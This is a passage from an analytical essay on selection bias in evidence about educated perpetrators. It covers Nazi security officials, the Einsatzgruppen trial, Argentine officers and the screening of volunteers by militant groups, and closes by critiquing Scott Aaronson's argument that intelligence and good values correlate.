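Gläßel and Scharpf extended the work in a book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship* (2026). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), the book uses career data on 15,000 Argentine officers and describes two ways out of a stalled career. An officer can take a "detour" through a unit that does the regime's dirty work, or try to force his way up by joining a coup. The book also includes case studies from Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Gambia. In his review, the political scientist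 Austin Matthews admired the Argentine data but was less persuaded that the findings apply to the other countries, where the evidence is much thinner.

### Graduates whom no rule required

Together, the German entry rules and the Argentine findings suggest that educated officials planned the crime and men with poorer records carried it out. Scharpf and Gläßel mention some evidence for this from Germany, where the leadership tended to give well-educated members of the secret police administrative work and leave the hands-on repression to others.

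The SS and police delegation at Wannsee does not fit a division of labour in which graduates plan and others kill. Its chief planners, Heydrich, Müller and Eichmann, had no degrees. The two members with doctorates, Rudolf Lange and Eberhard Schöngarth, were there partly because they had experience of mass shooting. Lange had for a time led a unit that murdered roughly 60,000 Jews in Latvia by December 1941, and he personally commanded killings outside Riga. Schöngarth formed a unit that shot 4,000 Jewish men in eastern Galicia. Two men are a small sample, but DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) also lists lawyers, professors, art historians, dentists and a pastor among the newcomers in the upper ranks of the Einsatzgruppen. The division may hold between these commanders and the ordinary policemen under them, but it clearly does not hold among the commanders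 themselves.

The art historians are also hard to explain by entry rules. Ministries recruited lawyers, and a degree in art history or German literature would not have met their requirements. The SS intelligence service had no general degree requirement, as Heydrich's career shows. Yet roughly 32 of Wildt's 221 leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, or 15%, had humanities degrees, while only 2% or so of German men had a degree in *any* subject. So even if an entry rule accounted for every lawyer, economist and doctor in the office, humanities graduates alone would still be about seven times as common among its leaders as graduates of all kinds were among German men.

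Gläßel and Scharpf answer that educated people can have stalled careers too. In University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?*, Scharpf points out that the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between 1919 and 1933, had more graduates than its labour market could absorb. Many ambitious young people with good degrees therefore had little to lose from a change of system. This would also fit Zakharov's model, in which officials depend on a ruler because they lack a good alternative. A philosophy graduate in the Depression might have had alternatives no better than those of a mediocre army officer in Buenos Aires.

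The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test. Career pressure is now supposed to explain both why a secret police force in Argentina would attract people with poor records and why the leaders of one in Germany had unusually good ones. To check the German case, a historian would need to know which graduates had poor prospects and whether they were the ones who joined. DW notes that Germany has no comprehensive dataset comparable to the Argentine one, so Gläßel and Scharpf rely on individual biographies.

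One of these is the life of Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an opera singer who left the state theatre in Kassel in 1935 to run a cultural department in the SS intelligence service. He later commanded part of an Einsatzgruppe and ordered and carried out shootings. Gläßel attributes his path to "plain career pressure". But Klingelhöfer had joined an antisemitic association in 1920, and before he entered the service he had published a book about the supposed influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia. Heydrich and Himmler personally chose commanders like him. He may well have wanted promotion, but his record supports at least as well the view that he believed in the cause and that his superiors picked him partly because of it.

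The surplus of graduates can explain why humanities graduates applied to the SS intelligence service, but not why the service filled so many of its leading posts with them. Hertie School's *Making a career in dictatorship* (2026) describes the kind of institution that attracts officials whose careers have stalled as a "second ladder", with plenty of resources and low barriers to entry. Such an organisation should be open to everyone whose career has gone wrong. In the Germany of the early 1930s, the great majority of people without work or prospects had not attended university, so the service had many other people to choose from.

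## How armed groups choose among volunteers

An organisation with more applicants than places can take the ones it likes best, as the SS intelligence service could during the Depression. Armed groups outside the state sometimes have the same choice. In the late 1990s Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates. A Hamas leader complained to her of "the hordes of young men who beat on our doors" to ask for suicide missions. Krueger and Malečková (2003) quote him in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* and remark that discussions of terrorism often neglect the demand side, meaning which recruits the organisations want.

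### Who volunteers and who gets in

In *The Quality of Terror* (2005), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita models the interaction between a government, a terrorist organisation and its potential volunteers. In the model, each potential volunteer compares joining with holding an ordinary job. Able, educated people would give up higher wages by joining, so most volunteers have low ability or little education. The organisation then screens the volunteers and keeps the best.

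Bueno de Mesquita built a model to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict: terrorist operatives are not especially poor or uneducated, yet terrorism tends to accompany recessions and a lack of economic opportunity. In the model, people volunteer because they lack economic opportunity, and armed groups select the more educated volunteers. A government crackdown can raise or lower recruitment, because it makes attacks less likely to succeed but also damages the economy and turns people against the government.

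Armed groups want able people for ordinary reasons. *Tactical response*, in the University of Chicago Magazine, quotes a lecturer as saying that "Terrorist organizations, like any employer, select the best people they can find."

The less educated volunteers need not have worse values. Two men may support the cause equally, but one stays at home because he has a job at a bank. Even a complete list of volunteers would show who was willing to join given what they personally had to give up, which is quite different from showing what they wanted.

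### A worked example

Suppose a country has 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 are graduates. An armed group needs 80 members and takes graduates first.

| | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Share who volunteer | 0.5% | 1.125% |
| Volunteers | 100 | 900 |
| Members | 80 | 0 |

Graduates are 20% of the population, 10% of the volunteers and 100% of the members. They volunteered at 0.44 times the rate of other people. A researcher who compared the members with the population would conclude that education strongly encourages terrorism, when in this country it discourages people from volunteering.

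Graduates can be over-represented among the members even if the group's preference for them is less extreme. As with the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, the comparison between graduates and others has two factors, which here are their relative rates of volunteering and of acceptance. Graduates volunteer at 0.44 times the rate of others, so they will be over-represented whenever the group accepts graduate volunteers at more than 2.25 times the rate of other volunteers.

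The share of graduates also depends on the size of the group. If the group needs 400 members, it takes all 100 graduates and 300 other people, so 25% of its members are graduates. If it needs 500, the share is 20%, the same as in the population. That group would seem to support the no-correlation claim, even though graduates are less than half as likely as others to volunteer. The share falls to 10%, fully reflecting graduates' reluctance to volunteer, only if the group accepts all 1,000 volunteers.

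Screening of this kind would also explain the number of humanities graduates in the SS intelligence service. If the service preferred educated applicants, graduates need not have been any keener than others to apply.

### Hezbollah's dead fighters

Krueger and Malečková's main evidence on education comes from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement. They used biographies of 129 members of its military wing who died between 1982 and 1994. The researcher Eli Hurvitz had extracted these biographies from the movement's weekly newspaper. They compared the members with 120,796 Lebanese aged 15 to 38 in a 1996 household survey.

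Among the 78 Lebanese fighters with known schooling, 47% had attended secondary school or university, against 38% of the Lebanese population, an odds ratio of about 1.4. The whole difference is at secondary level, since 14% of the fighters and 15% of the population had been to university. The fighters were also more likely to have had almost no schooling: 22% were illiterate or could only read and write, against 13% of the population.

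Many of the fighters came from Beirut, where people are better educated than in the rest of the country. Once Krueger and Malečková adjusted for age and region, the odds ratio for secondary schooling fell to about 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.6. When they restricted the comparison to Beirut and the mainly Shiite districts, the odds ratio was 1.3, still not statistically significant at the usual level. For the 51 fighters whose schooling was unknown, they used the average of the rest.

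They call the findings "suggestive, but not definitive", which seems right. Later writers have been less careful. Azam (2010), in *Why Suicide-Terrorists Get Educated, and What to Do About It*, cites the same article as showing that terrorists, "especially from Hezbollah", are better educated than the populations they come from. The Hezbollah data do count against the once popular idea that militants are mostly ignorant. But they are ill-suited to testing whether groups screen volunteers for difficult missions, since only three of the 129 militants died in suicide attacks and the most common activity was an assault on a military post. If foot soldiers were more likely to die than specialists, the dead would also be less educated than the membership as a whole.

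### Palestinian suicide attackers

The overrepresentation of educated people is clearer among Palestinian suicide attackers. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, used Israeli Security Agency reports on all 157 who attacked or tried to attack between September 2000 and December 2006. Thirty-one of them, or 20%, had attended or were attending higher education, compared with 8% of Palestinians in general, an odds ratio of 2.8. The comparison is imperfect because 139 of the attackers were men between 15 and 35, and young Palestinians had more schooling than their elders. But Krueger and Malečková report that in an earlier dataset compiled by Berrebi, suicide bombers remained better educated than other Palestinians after he controlled for age and region.

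The groups had reason to value competence. Thirty-nine of the 157 attackers failed because their explosives went off too early or not at all, Israeli forces stopped them, or they changed their minds. Benmelech and Berrebi found in 2007 that older, better educated or more experienced attackers tended to receive more important targets, and that at such targets they killed more people and were less likely to fail. This is what one would expect if the groups assessed their people and gave the hardest tasks to the best of them.

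Benmelech and colleagues then tested the screening model's prediction that, if a group already has more volunteers than it needs, a bad economy should change who carries out attacks more than how many attacks there are. Suppose the group in the worked example needs 400 members, and a recession doubles the rate at which graduates volunteer. The group can now take 200 graduates instead of 100, so their share of the membership rises from 25% to 50%, while the number of members stays at 400.

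The Palestinian results roughly follow this pattern. When a district's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, the probability that an attacker from that district had some higher education rose by 1.37 points in the next quarter. Attackers were also more likely to strike large cities after unemployment rose. The number of attacks was not consistently related to unemployment after the researchers controlled for differences between years.

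However, the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Without controlling for year, the estimate is 1.06 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is 0.61 points in the shorter period with data on Israeli curfews. Some instability is expected with only 31 educated attackers. Other research on recessions is also divided. Benmelech and colleagues list five studies that find no correlation between economic conditions and the frequency of terrorism, while Azam cites two that find more terrorism in downturns.

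The two Palestinian uprisings do not fit a simple economic explanation. The first began in December 1987, during a period when real wages for college graduates fell by about 30% (1985 to 1988). The second began in September 2000, after unemployment had dropped from 49% in March 1996 to 17% in spring 2000.

If the groups had many volunteers and took the best educated first, as the strict version of screening holds, it is also odd that 126 of the 157 attackers had no higher education. Either educated volunteers were scarce, or the groups cared more about other qualities.

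### Screening for commitment

Hassan's interviews suggest that the groups also cared about commitment, age and family responsibilities. A planner for Palestinian Islamic Jihad told her that his group examined a candidate's motives to make sure he was committed. The groups generally turned away people under 18, married people with family responsibilities and anyone who was a family's only earner. They did not always apply the age limit, since the youngest attacker in the later Israeli data was 12.

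Economists have modelled this selection. In McBride and Richardson's *Stopping Suicide Attacks* (2010), a recruiter looks for people who have both strong ties to a religious group, which make them likely to go through with an attack, and skills, which make them likely to succeed. Such people are hard to find because skilled people lose more by devoting their time to the group. Arce and Siqueira, in *Motivating Operatives for Suicide Missions and Conventional Terrorist Attacks*, study how an organisation can select operatives when it cannot observe whether their motives are selfish or social.

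A recruiter who cares only about commitment might still end up with educated members. Krueger and Malečková suggest that a high level of education probably signals determination as well as competence. But if educated volunteers really are more committed to the cause, that difference among the volunteers partly explains why members are educated, and screening merely amplifies its effect.

### Does education make people more willing?

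People give up much less by answering a poll than by joining an armed group, so their answers should depend less on what they have to lose. In December 2001 the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research interviewed 1,357 adults in the West Bank and Gaza, and Krueger and Malečková obtained the answers by level of education. Among illiterate respondents, 72% supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 86% of those with secondary schooling. Support exceeded opposition by 46 percentage points among the illiterate, 63 among those with elementary schooling, 67 for middle school, 74 for secondary school and 68 for people with more education than that. Support was therefore higher among people with some schooling, but it did not rise at every stage. The unemployed were less supportive than students or professionals.

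These results come from one conflict at one of its worst moments. Mousseau (2011) analysed what nearly 8,000 Muslims in 14 countries thought of terrorism in defence of Islam. Of the factors he tested, including education and religiosity, only poverty among city dwellers was associated with approval.

Several theorists think that education itself makes some people more willing to attack. Azam proposed that educated people care more about the next generation's welfare and will sacrifice more to secure it. Others emphasise social pressure, especially on students who live far from their families and form closed circles with one another.

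Azam's 2010 model allows for either mechanism. People decide whether to study without knowing how it will change their outlook. Afterwards each graduate discovers how much he values a terrorist mission, and he carries one out if that value exceeds a skilled worker's wage. Education can therefore produce volunteers without making people more sympathetic to terrorism on average. For example, if unskilled work pays 10 and every uneducated person values a mission at 8, none of them volunteers. If skilled work pays 15, and studying leaves nine graduates in ten valuing a mission at 7 and the tenth at 17, the average is still 8, but one graduate in ten volunteers.

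The model goes too far in the other direction, since it includes no uneducated terrorists. Azam acknowledges that some exist but sets them aside as a minority, although most of the Palestinian attackers had no higher education. A less extreme model could keep his idea that education makes people's views more varied. That idea may also help explain the excess of engineers among Islamist militants, since the field of study seems to matter there and screening for general skill may not fully account for it.

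### Militants compared with peaceful activists

All of these comparisons set militants against the general population, most of whom take little part in politics. Alexander Lee's *Who Becomes a Terrorist?* (2011) instead compares violent and peaceful activists who wanted Bengal to be independent from Britain. The violent activists were better educated and had higher-status jobs than the average Bengali, but they were less educated and less wealthy than the peaceful activists. The direction of the result therefore depends on the comparison group. The same might be true of the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office if historians could compare them with officials of equal rank.

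Lee explains the pattern without assuming that armed groups select among volunteers. Lee argues that educated and prosperous people are more likely to take part in politics of every sort, which is why militants are better educated and better off than the general population. Among people who are already active, those with more to lose prefer peaceful methods. Krueger and Malečková similarly suggest that terrorism resembles a violent form of political engagement. Lee's account is consistent with Bueno de Mesquita's assumption that good prospects deter people from violence, but applies it only to people who already care about politics.

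Both groups of Bengalis in Lee's comparison wanted independence, and they differed largely in the means they were prepared to use. A finding that the more educated activists chose peaceful means would therefore not show that they had different final goals. Peaceful organisations also choose their members, and a party that prefers educated organisers would widen the gap in education between the two groups.

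### Telling supply from screening

The most direct evidence would be a group's complete file of applications, including rejected ones. With that file and a census, a researcher could compare how often graduates and non-graduates volunteered and how often the group accepted them. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, graduates volunteer less often than others, but the group accepts them more often. If education instead makes people more willing to volunteer and the group does not screen, graduates should volunteer more often and get in at about the same rate as others. Recruiters' notes on applicants would help show whether the group chose for skill or commitment.

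Benmelech and colleagues say that their data avoid selection bias because they cover every suicide attacker, including those who failed. That is true for questions about attackers, but not for questions about who was willing to become one, because the data leave out the young men whom Hamas sent home.

A researcher who has no data on rejected applications could look at a group that suddenly needs many more people. In the worked example, growth from 80 members to 1,000 would cut the share of graduates from 100% to 10%, because the group would have to accept every volunteer. If the group had never screened volunteers and education had made people more eager to join, the share of graduates would stay about the same as the group grew.

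## Which perpetrators the historical record preserves

Recruiters for Palestinian armed groups chose which young men became attackers, but other people, often working years after the crime, determine which perpetrators become known. For a history book to mention a murderer's doctorate, he must have interested a historian, and he usually must also have held a post that produced paperwork, survived the war and been caught by investigators. The result is survivorship, the selection effect that arises when only some cases leave a record or become known.

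A filter of this kind changes the apparent level of education only if graduates pass through it at a different rate from other people. Holding a documented post clearly favours graduates. A commander's name appears on the reports he signs, while the name of the man who guarded the pit may not appear anywhere. The effect of survival is less clear, because a desk in Berlin was safer than the front, but the most senior men had the most reason to kill themselves at the end of the war. The effect of escape is also unclear, because an educated man had contacts and a profession to return to but was easier to identify from captured files.

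### The Einsatzgruppen trial

The best-known group of educated killers were the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen whom an American tribunal tried in Nuremberg in 1947 and 1948. "Each man at the bar has had the benefit of considerable schooling," the judges wrote in the judgment, a page of which the website PHDN reproduces. They counted eight lawyers, a university professor, a dentist, an art expert, a former minister and an opera singer. The singer was Waldemar Klingelhöfer, who had left the theatre in Kassel for the SS. The judges also remarked on how often academic titles came up in discussions of enormous atrocities.

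The historian Hilary Earl wrote the first comprehensive account of the trial. In a prize citation for her book, the Central European History Society (2025) says she argues persuasively that the trial had a lasting influence on how people understand Nazi perpetrators. DW's list of professions in the upper ranks of the Einsatzgruppen closely matches the judges' list, so it may well describe the defendants rather than the commanders in general.

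The trial was one of twelve that the Americans held at Nuremberg after the international trial of Hermann Göring and other leaders. Telford Taylor, the lawyer in charge, wanted samples from the worst-offending parts of the Nazi system. As Earl explains in *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958*, he chose five groups: doctors and lawyers, the SS and police, industrialists and financiers, military leaders, and government ministers. The 185 people indicted held a great many degrees, partly because Taylor had made doctors and lawyers one of the groups.

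Benjamin Ferencz, who led the prosecution in the Einsatzgruppen case, had about 3,000 possible defendants. In *Preparing for Trial*, he describes how his staff reduced them to 24, the number of seats in the dock, and remarks that a lottery "might have been almost as good". The staff drew up a fairly complete roster of officers and sent it to the Allied prison camps. They gave priority to men the Americans were already holding at Nuremberg as potential witnesses, which presumably favoured senior officials who knew a lot. Defendants also had to be fit to stand trial and be named prominently in the captured documents. Ferencz, a former sergeant, ruled out enlisted men because he thought armies usually punished the bottom ranks and spared the top.

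The prosecutor writes that he wanted, above all, men of senior rank, along with "the most educated killers we could lay our hands on". In an interview published by KPBS (2016), he said that he had selected the men "on the basis of their rank and their education" and that many of them had PhDs. So by his own account, the most famous sample of educated perpetrators was selected partly for education.

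Ferencz gave these accounts in old age, and their details differ. The dock has 24 seats in the written account and 22 in the interview, which he gave at 96. In another version, published by War on the Rocks, he describes ordering arrests "according to rank", starting at the top. He may later have remembered the many doctors of law in the dock as something he had planned. Selecting by rank alone would have put many graduates there, so we cannot tell how much his interest in education affected the selection.

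Invented numbers can at least show how the steps work. Suppose that 5% of the 3,000 men were graduates.

| Stage | Graduates | Others | Share of graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 150 | 2,850 | 5% |
| Officers | 90 | 114 | 44% |
| Officers in custody and fit for trial | 30 | 38 | 44% |
| Defendants | 18 | 6 | 75% |

In this example, 60% of the graduates were officers, against 4% of the others. Death, escape and illness then remove two thirds of the officers in each group, which does not change the share of officers who are graduates. The prosecutor chooses 18 of the 30 remaining graduates and 6 of the 38 others. If he had chosen the 24 by lot, ten or eleven would have been graduates.

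In her dissertation on the trial, Earl (2002) concluded that the defendants were similar in attributes such as age and education. A prosecutor who chooses senior officers from one organisation, partly for their education, should expect such a group. This selection does not weaken the possibility claim, but it means that the proportion of graduates among the defendants cannot be used to estimate the proportion among the 3,000.

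It is even less of a guide to the killers in the occupied Soviet Union as a whole. Historians used to think that the Einsatzgruppen alone had murdered about a million Jews there. Earl notes that Himmler sent them thousands of reinforcements from the criminal police, the order police, the armed SS and the army, none of whom would have been on Ferencz's roster of Einsatzgruppen officers.

Death and illness also kept some of the most important perpetrators from being judged. Four men led the Einsatzgruppen into the Soviet Union in June 1941: Franz Walter Stahlecker, Arthur Nebe, Otto Rasch and Otto Ohlendorf. Only Ohlendorf received a verdict. Stahlecker and Nebe were dead by the end of the war. Rasch, whose unit reported shooting 33,771 Jews at Babi Yar, came into court on a stretcher with advanced Parkinson's disease, and the tribunal dropped him from the case. He held two doctorates, so losing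 him made the men who were tried look slightly less educated. Another defendant, Emil Hausmann, killed himself after receiving the indictment.

A trial also produces biographical material about the defendants. All of them testified, and their lawyers submitted 549 affidavits, mostly about character, from schoolteachers, clergymen, relatives, friends and colleagues. Historians can use such papers to reconstruct a defendant's youth in some detail. Most other members of the Einsatzgruppen never had a lawyer to collect such affidavits for them.

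### How Wildt's group came about

Earl reports that ten of the 24 men indicted came from the Reich Security Main Office. Anyone who cites both the trial and Wildt's figures as evidence of educated killers is therefore probably counting some of the same men twice.

Wildt chose people by the posts they had held, so his study largely avoids the bias toward perpetrators who stood trial. This matters because Arndt reports that few of the office's members killed themselves or were tried, and that most resumed ordinary lives. But restricting the study to the 400 or so senior posts leaves out nearly seven in eight of the office's staff, presumably including the typists, drivers and junior detectives. That restriction is reasonable in a book about leaders, but it makes the result misleading when someone quotes it as a fact about "the SS" or "the Nazis".

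In 2002 the Hamburg Institute for Social Research described the project as an analysis of about 400 biographies of department heads, unit heads and other responsible officials, but the statistics in Wildt's book cover 221 people. Neither the institute nor Arndt explains the difference.

If 179 people are missing, the share of graduates among all 400 could be from 37%, if none of the missing had a degree, to 82%, if they all did. The institute's statement that a majority had degrees narrows this range if it applies to all 400, because at least 54 of the missing 179, or 30%, must then have been graduates.

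The real share was probably somewhat below two thirds, because graduates are easier to document. German universities required doctoral candidates to publish their dissertations, often with a short autobiography at the back. Student societies and professional bodies also kept membership lists. A man who left school at 14 and joined the police might appear only in his personnel file, which someone may have burned in 1945.

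Hans Rössner, a departmental official whom Arndt uses to open his review, shows how extensive a record an educated man can leave. Rössner had a degree in German studies and had been a research assistant at the University of Bonn, where he was involved in the campaign to strip the novelist Thomas Mann of his citizenship. His dissertation deplored Jewish influence on the circle around the poet Stefan George. After the war he became publishing director at Piper Verlag and corresponded with the philosopher Hannah Arendt about her books, and he tried to persuade her to keep the word "Jewess" out of a subtitle. She never learned who he was. An obscure colleague with no dissertation and no famous correspondent could have done more harm, but a reviewer would probably not have opened with him.

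Writings and biographers thus both make perpetrators look more educated than they were as a group. The effect of biographers may be stronger, because a murderous scholar surprises people more than a murderous policeman does. An author looking for a subject, or a reviewer looking for an opening, will therefore prefer the scholar.

### Changes in whom historians studied

The perceived education of Nazi killers has changed several times since 1945. Szejnmann's *Perpetrators of the Holocaust* traces these changes in research and public debate. Just after the war, attention focused on Hitler, a few other leaders and the SS, which Eugen Kogon described as a refuge for inferior minds. After Adolf Eichmann's trial in 1961, people came to see the typical perpetrator as a mediocre official who obeyed orders. Eichmann, who had no degree, had been in hiding during the American trials, so a writer in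 1948 could not have based a theory on him.

In 1992 the historian Christopher Browning published a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men who shot at least 38,000 Jews. The men were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, mostly working-class or lower-middle-class. Browning could study them because West German prosecutors had investigated the battalion in the 1960s. Other historians in the 1990s studied the economists, statisticians and doctors who planned the killing, or the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, and found highly trained professionals.

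Szejnmann's account reconciles these findings reasonably well. The core group near the top were educated, committed men, while the shooters were mainly a cross-section of German and Austrian society in which no educational group "proved immune to involvement". A reader who knows only one part of this literature will get a badly distorted idea of the whole.

Some kinds of perpetrator hardly appeared in the literature for decades. About 3,500 women worked as concentration camp guards, roughly a tenth of the total, and historians almost completely neglected them until fairly recently. Countries that Germany had occupied preferred not to discuss local collaborators. Many of these perpetrators probably had little schooling, so leaving them out would make perpetrators as a group look more educated than they were.

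Academic embarrassment would have lowered the share of educated perpetrators in the historical record. Szejnmann points out that German historians had helped to justify the Nazi regime's claims to eastern Europe, and that they and their protégés held university chairs after 1945. For a long time, West German scholars largely ignored the huge amount of evidence prosecutors had collected. Professors who had served the regime had little reason to look for other educated people who had done the same.

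### Michael Mann's 1,581 biographies

One remedy for a narrow sample is a much larger one. The sociologist Michael Mann collected biographical information on 1,581 presumed German war criminals and asked whether they were ordinary Germans or convinced Nazis. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* summarises his results and quotes him calling the group "the largest and most representative sample of mass murderers yet studied".

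Ninety-five percent of the perpetrators Mann studied were men. Ethnic Germans from territories that Germany had lost after the First World War, such as Alsace-Lorraine, were especially overrepresented, as were people from threatened border regions. Mann thinks these circumstances inflamed their nationalism. The Sudeten Germans of Czechoslovakia were an exception, which Mann connects with their fairly good treatment between the wars. He notes that fewer than 2% belonged to the Nazi Party when Hitler marched in, but that figure is low partly because most Sudeten German nationalists belonged to a separate party led by Konrad Henlein.

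Mann thought the women, the Sudeten Germans and the ethnic Germans recruited abroad during the war were the most likely to be "ordinary" people. Most of the remaining 90% had some previous Nazi record, including a large majority of those in the upper ranks. Of the men with known prewar histories, a third had taken part in serious violence or were known as especially fanatical Nazis.

The Wilson Quarterly reports no figures on education, but the finding about rank is still relevant to the argument from educated perpetrators. If senior men were both better educated and more committed to the cause, a collection of educated perpetrators will overrepresent convinced Nazis. Such men are better evidence for the possibility claim than a railway official who wanted to keep his salary, because they are more likely to have wanted the killing for its own sake, but they are weaker evidence about educated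 people in general.

Mann's figures for Police Battalion 101 give a rough measure of how conviction can skew a sample. Of the battalion's policemen, 38% belonged to the Nazi Party, about twice the level among German men at the time. Of the 13 who were convicted, ten (77%) did. Thirteen men picked at random would include ten or more party members only about once in 200 tries. Perhaps party members killed more eagerly, held higher posts, or were easier to convict. Whatever the reason, someone who knew only the convicted men would have estimated the battalion's party membership at twice its real level.

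The same could happen with education, and a sample as large as 1,581 doesn't remove the problem. In *Nazis, II* (2012), Mann acknowledges that knowledge of individual perpetrators relies heavily on testimony from postwar trials. If graduates were twice as likely as other perpetrators to come to trial, collecting ten times as many trial records would make the estimate of their share more precise without making it less biased.

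Mann himself warns about relying on defendants' accounts of their motives. They said they acted out of fear, discipline or bureaucratic routine, and denied any racist or murderous intent. Many claimed to have spent the war in the motor pool or the cookhouse. Few wanted to discuss their careers in the SS, and few incriminated one another. Mann observes that their accounts, taken at face value, would suggest they worked in an environment free of ideology.

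At the Einsatzgruppen trial, Ohlendorf maintained that he had followed an order from Hitler, and many later defendants said that refusing such orders would have cost them their lives. The criminologist Herbert Jäger examined this defence in the 1960s. According to Szejnmann, Jäger found no case in which someone who disobeyed a criminal order came to physical harm.

The selection of defendants for trial is therefore likely to make perpetrators look more educated than they were, and the testimony is likely to make them look less committed. The argument from educated perpetrators depends on their having been both educated and committed.

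### Aaronson's second-rate Nazis

Scott Aaronson considers the same educated Nazis and concludes that intelligence and good values tend to go together. He accepts the possibility claim, allowing that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paper clips, just as some brilliant people now care mostly about heroin. But he rejects the idea that the two are unrelated in practice, and calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The name has an exact meaning in statistics, where two traits can be drawn as arrows and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. The correlation is zero at 90 degrees and about 0.26 at 75 degrees.

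He begins with the universities, where he writes that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were "mostly mediocrities", resentful of first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideology. He names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

Unlike most lists of educated Nazis, this comparison includes only professional scholars, so entry rules and degrees cannot explain the result. If the ablest people in a profession were the least likely to support the regime, that would be good evidence against the no-correlation claim, at least among scholars. A historian could test this by taking every physics professor in Germany in 1932, asking experts who knew nothing of the professors' politics to rate the work each professor had published by then, and comparing the ratings of those who later joined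 the Nazi Party with the ratings of those who did not.

Aaronson instead names individuals, and he judges their ability already knowing their politics. Once people know that a professor was a Nazi, they may find his work easier to dismiss. Aaronson says that the philosopher Martin Heidegger is the sort of thinker he would have expected to become a Nazi even if he hadn't known. He may be right, but he can't check what he would have expected without that knowledge. His list of exceptions is also short. Philipp Lenard had a Nobel Prize, and an important branch of geometry is named after Oswald Teichmüller, but Heisenberg is a doubtful exception because he never joined the party.

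Fame can also make a regime's supporters look less able than its opponents when there was no difference between them. Imagine 1,000 professors, half of whom support a vicious regime. One in ten is first-rate, among supporters and opponents alike, so ability and politics are unrelated. Later generations remember all 100 first-rate professors for their work. They also remember 150 second-rate supporters, because the regime gave them prominent posts, and forget everyone else. Only 50 of the 200 remembered supporters are first-rate, compared with all 50 of the remembered opponents.

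Something similar probably happened in Germany. Planck and Hilbert were both over 70 in 1933 and had been famous for decades. A gifted 25-year-old opponent of the Nazis might never have obtained a post there, and no one would list an opponent who wasn't gifted. This illustrates Armstrong's point that famous people are mainly those whom their societies allowed to rise.

Even if a proper count confirmed Aaronson's impression, ambition might explain it. Second-rate scholars had more to gain from a regime that was dismissing their better colleagues, much as officers with poor grades had more to gain from joining Argentina's secret police. Able scholars would then have supported the regime less because they needed it less, regardless of their values.

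### The war as a test

Aaronson goes further and calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. He lists many of the scientists who built weapons and broke codes for the Allies, including Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing.

Several of these people changed countries because of racial laws, so the side they ended up on does not reveal their values. A law of April 1933 removed most Jewish scholars from German universities. Bethe, whose mother was Jewish, lost his post at Tübingen that year, and Szilard left Germany. Fermi left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his wife. Suppose a country has 1,000 scholars, 50 of them first-rate, and expels 200 for their ancestry, including 20 of the first-rate ones. First-rate scholars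 then make up 10% of the exiles and 3.75% of those who stayed, even if the two groups have identical values.

Aaronson can reply that the expulsions themselves resulted from the regime's values, so the government lost talent because it was vicious. This is the strongest form of his case, and it is quite plausible as a claim about states. But it shows bad values reducing ability, whereas his broader hope is that learning improves people's goals. The loss also depended on whom the Nazis hated, since an equally murderous government whose victims included few scientists would have kept its physicists.

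The outcome of the war is weak evidence even for the claim about states. Most of the German soldiers who died were fighting the Soviet Union, whose government had shot roughly 700,000 of its citizens in 1937 and 1938. The atomic bomb, the most famous achievement of the scientists on Aaronson's list, did nothing to defeat Germany, which surrendered two months before the first test. Codebreaking helped, but so did the far greater population and industrial output of the countries fighting Germany, which would have been a large advantage whichever side had the better values.

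Even without these complications, one war would be weak evidence. If morality had no effect on victory, the more moral of two otherwise evenly matched sides would still win half the time, whereas if morality guaranteed victory, that side would always win. Seeing the more moral side win once should therefore at most double someone's odds for the second hypothesis over the first. A serious test would need many wars, and raters who judge each side's morality without knowing who won.

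## Education as a measure of ability, and correlations among people who reached the top

Aaronson could judge the ability of Nazi professors from their research. Most perpetrators published no research, so writers usually infer ability from degrees and assume, for example, that a man with a doctorate in law must have been clever. Such a man probably was clever, but in Germany between the wars a degree also depended on sex, religion, family money and a willingness to sit examinations for years.

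### What a degree measured

In the summer of 1928, when many future leaders of the Reich Security Main Office were of student age, Germany had 17.5 students per 10,000 residents. Women made up 11.5% of the students, according to the enrolment table in German History in Documents and Images. Men were therefore about eight times as likely as women to be students, a gap that differences in ability cannot explain.

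University attendance also varied by religion. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported Prussian government figures showing that 6.3% of students at Prussian universities in 1924–25 were Jewish, when Jews made up about 1% of Prussia's population. After 1933 the Nazi government pushed Jews out of the universities, so a young German might lack a degree simply because of his ancestry. The agency later reported an official count of 538 Jews, 323 of them foreign citizens, among 89,093 students.

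The best evidence on how family money affected access to college comes from the United States. Hendricks, Herrington and Schoellman (2021), in *College Quality and Attendance Patterns*, found that family background was a better predictor of college attendance than academic ability before the Second World War, and a worse one afterwards. They attribute the change to a surge in attendance, which left the better colleges with more applicants than places and led them to select by ability. In Germany, parents often determined whether a child would go to university when the child was about ten, by deciding whether to pay for an academic secondary school.

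A degree also takes years of doing what teachers ask, and a German lawyer then spent several more years in training under senior officials. People who dislike authority presumably drop out more often. If officials with degrees were more willing than others to carry out criminal orders, the reason might be their obedience rather than their intelligence.

Degrees also miss some able people. Eichmann had no degree, but organising deportations from across occupied Europe during the war took a good deal of what Bostrom calls intelligence.

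### Schooling and tested intelligence

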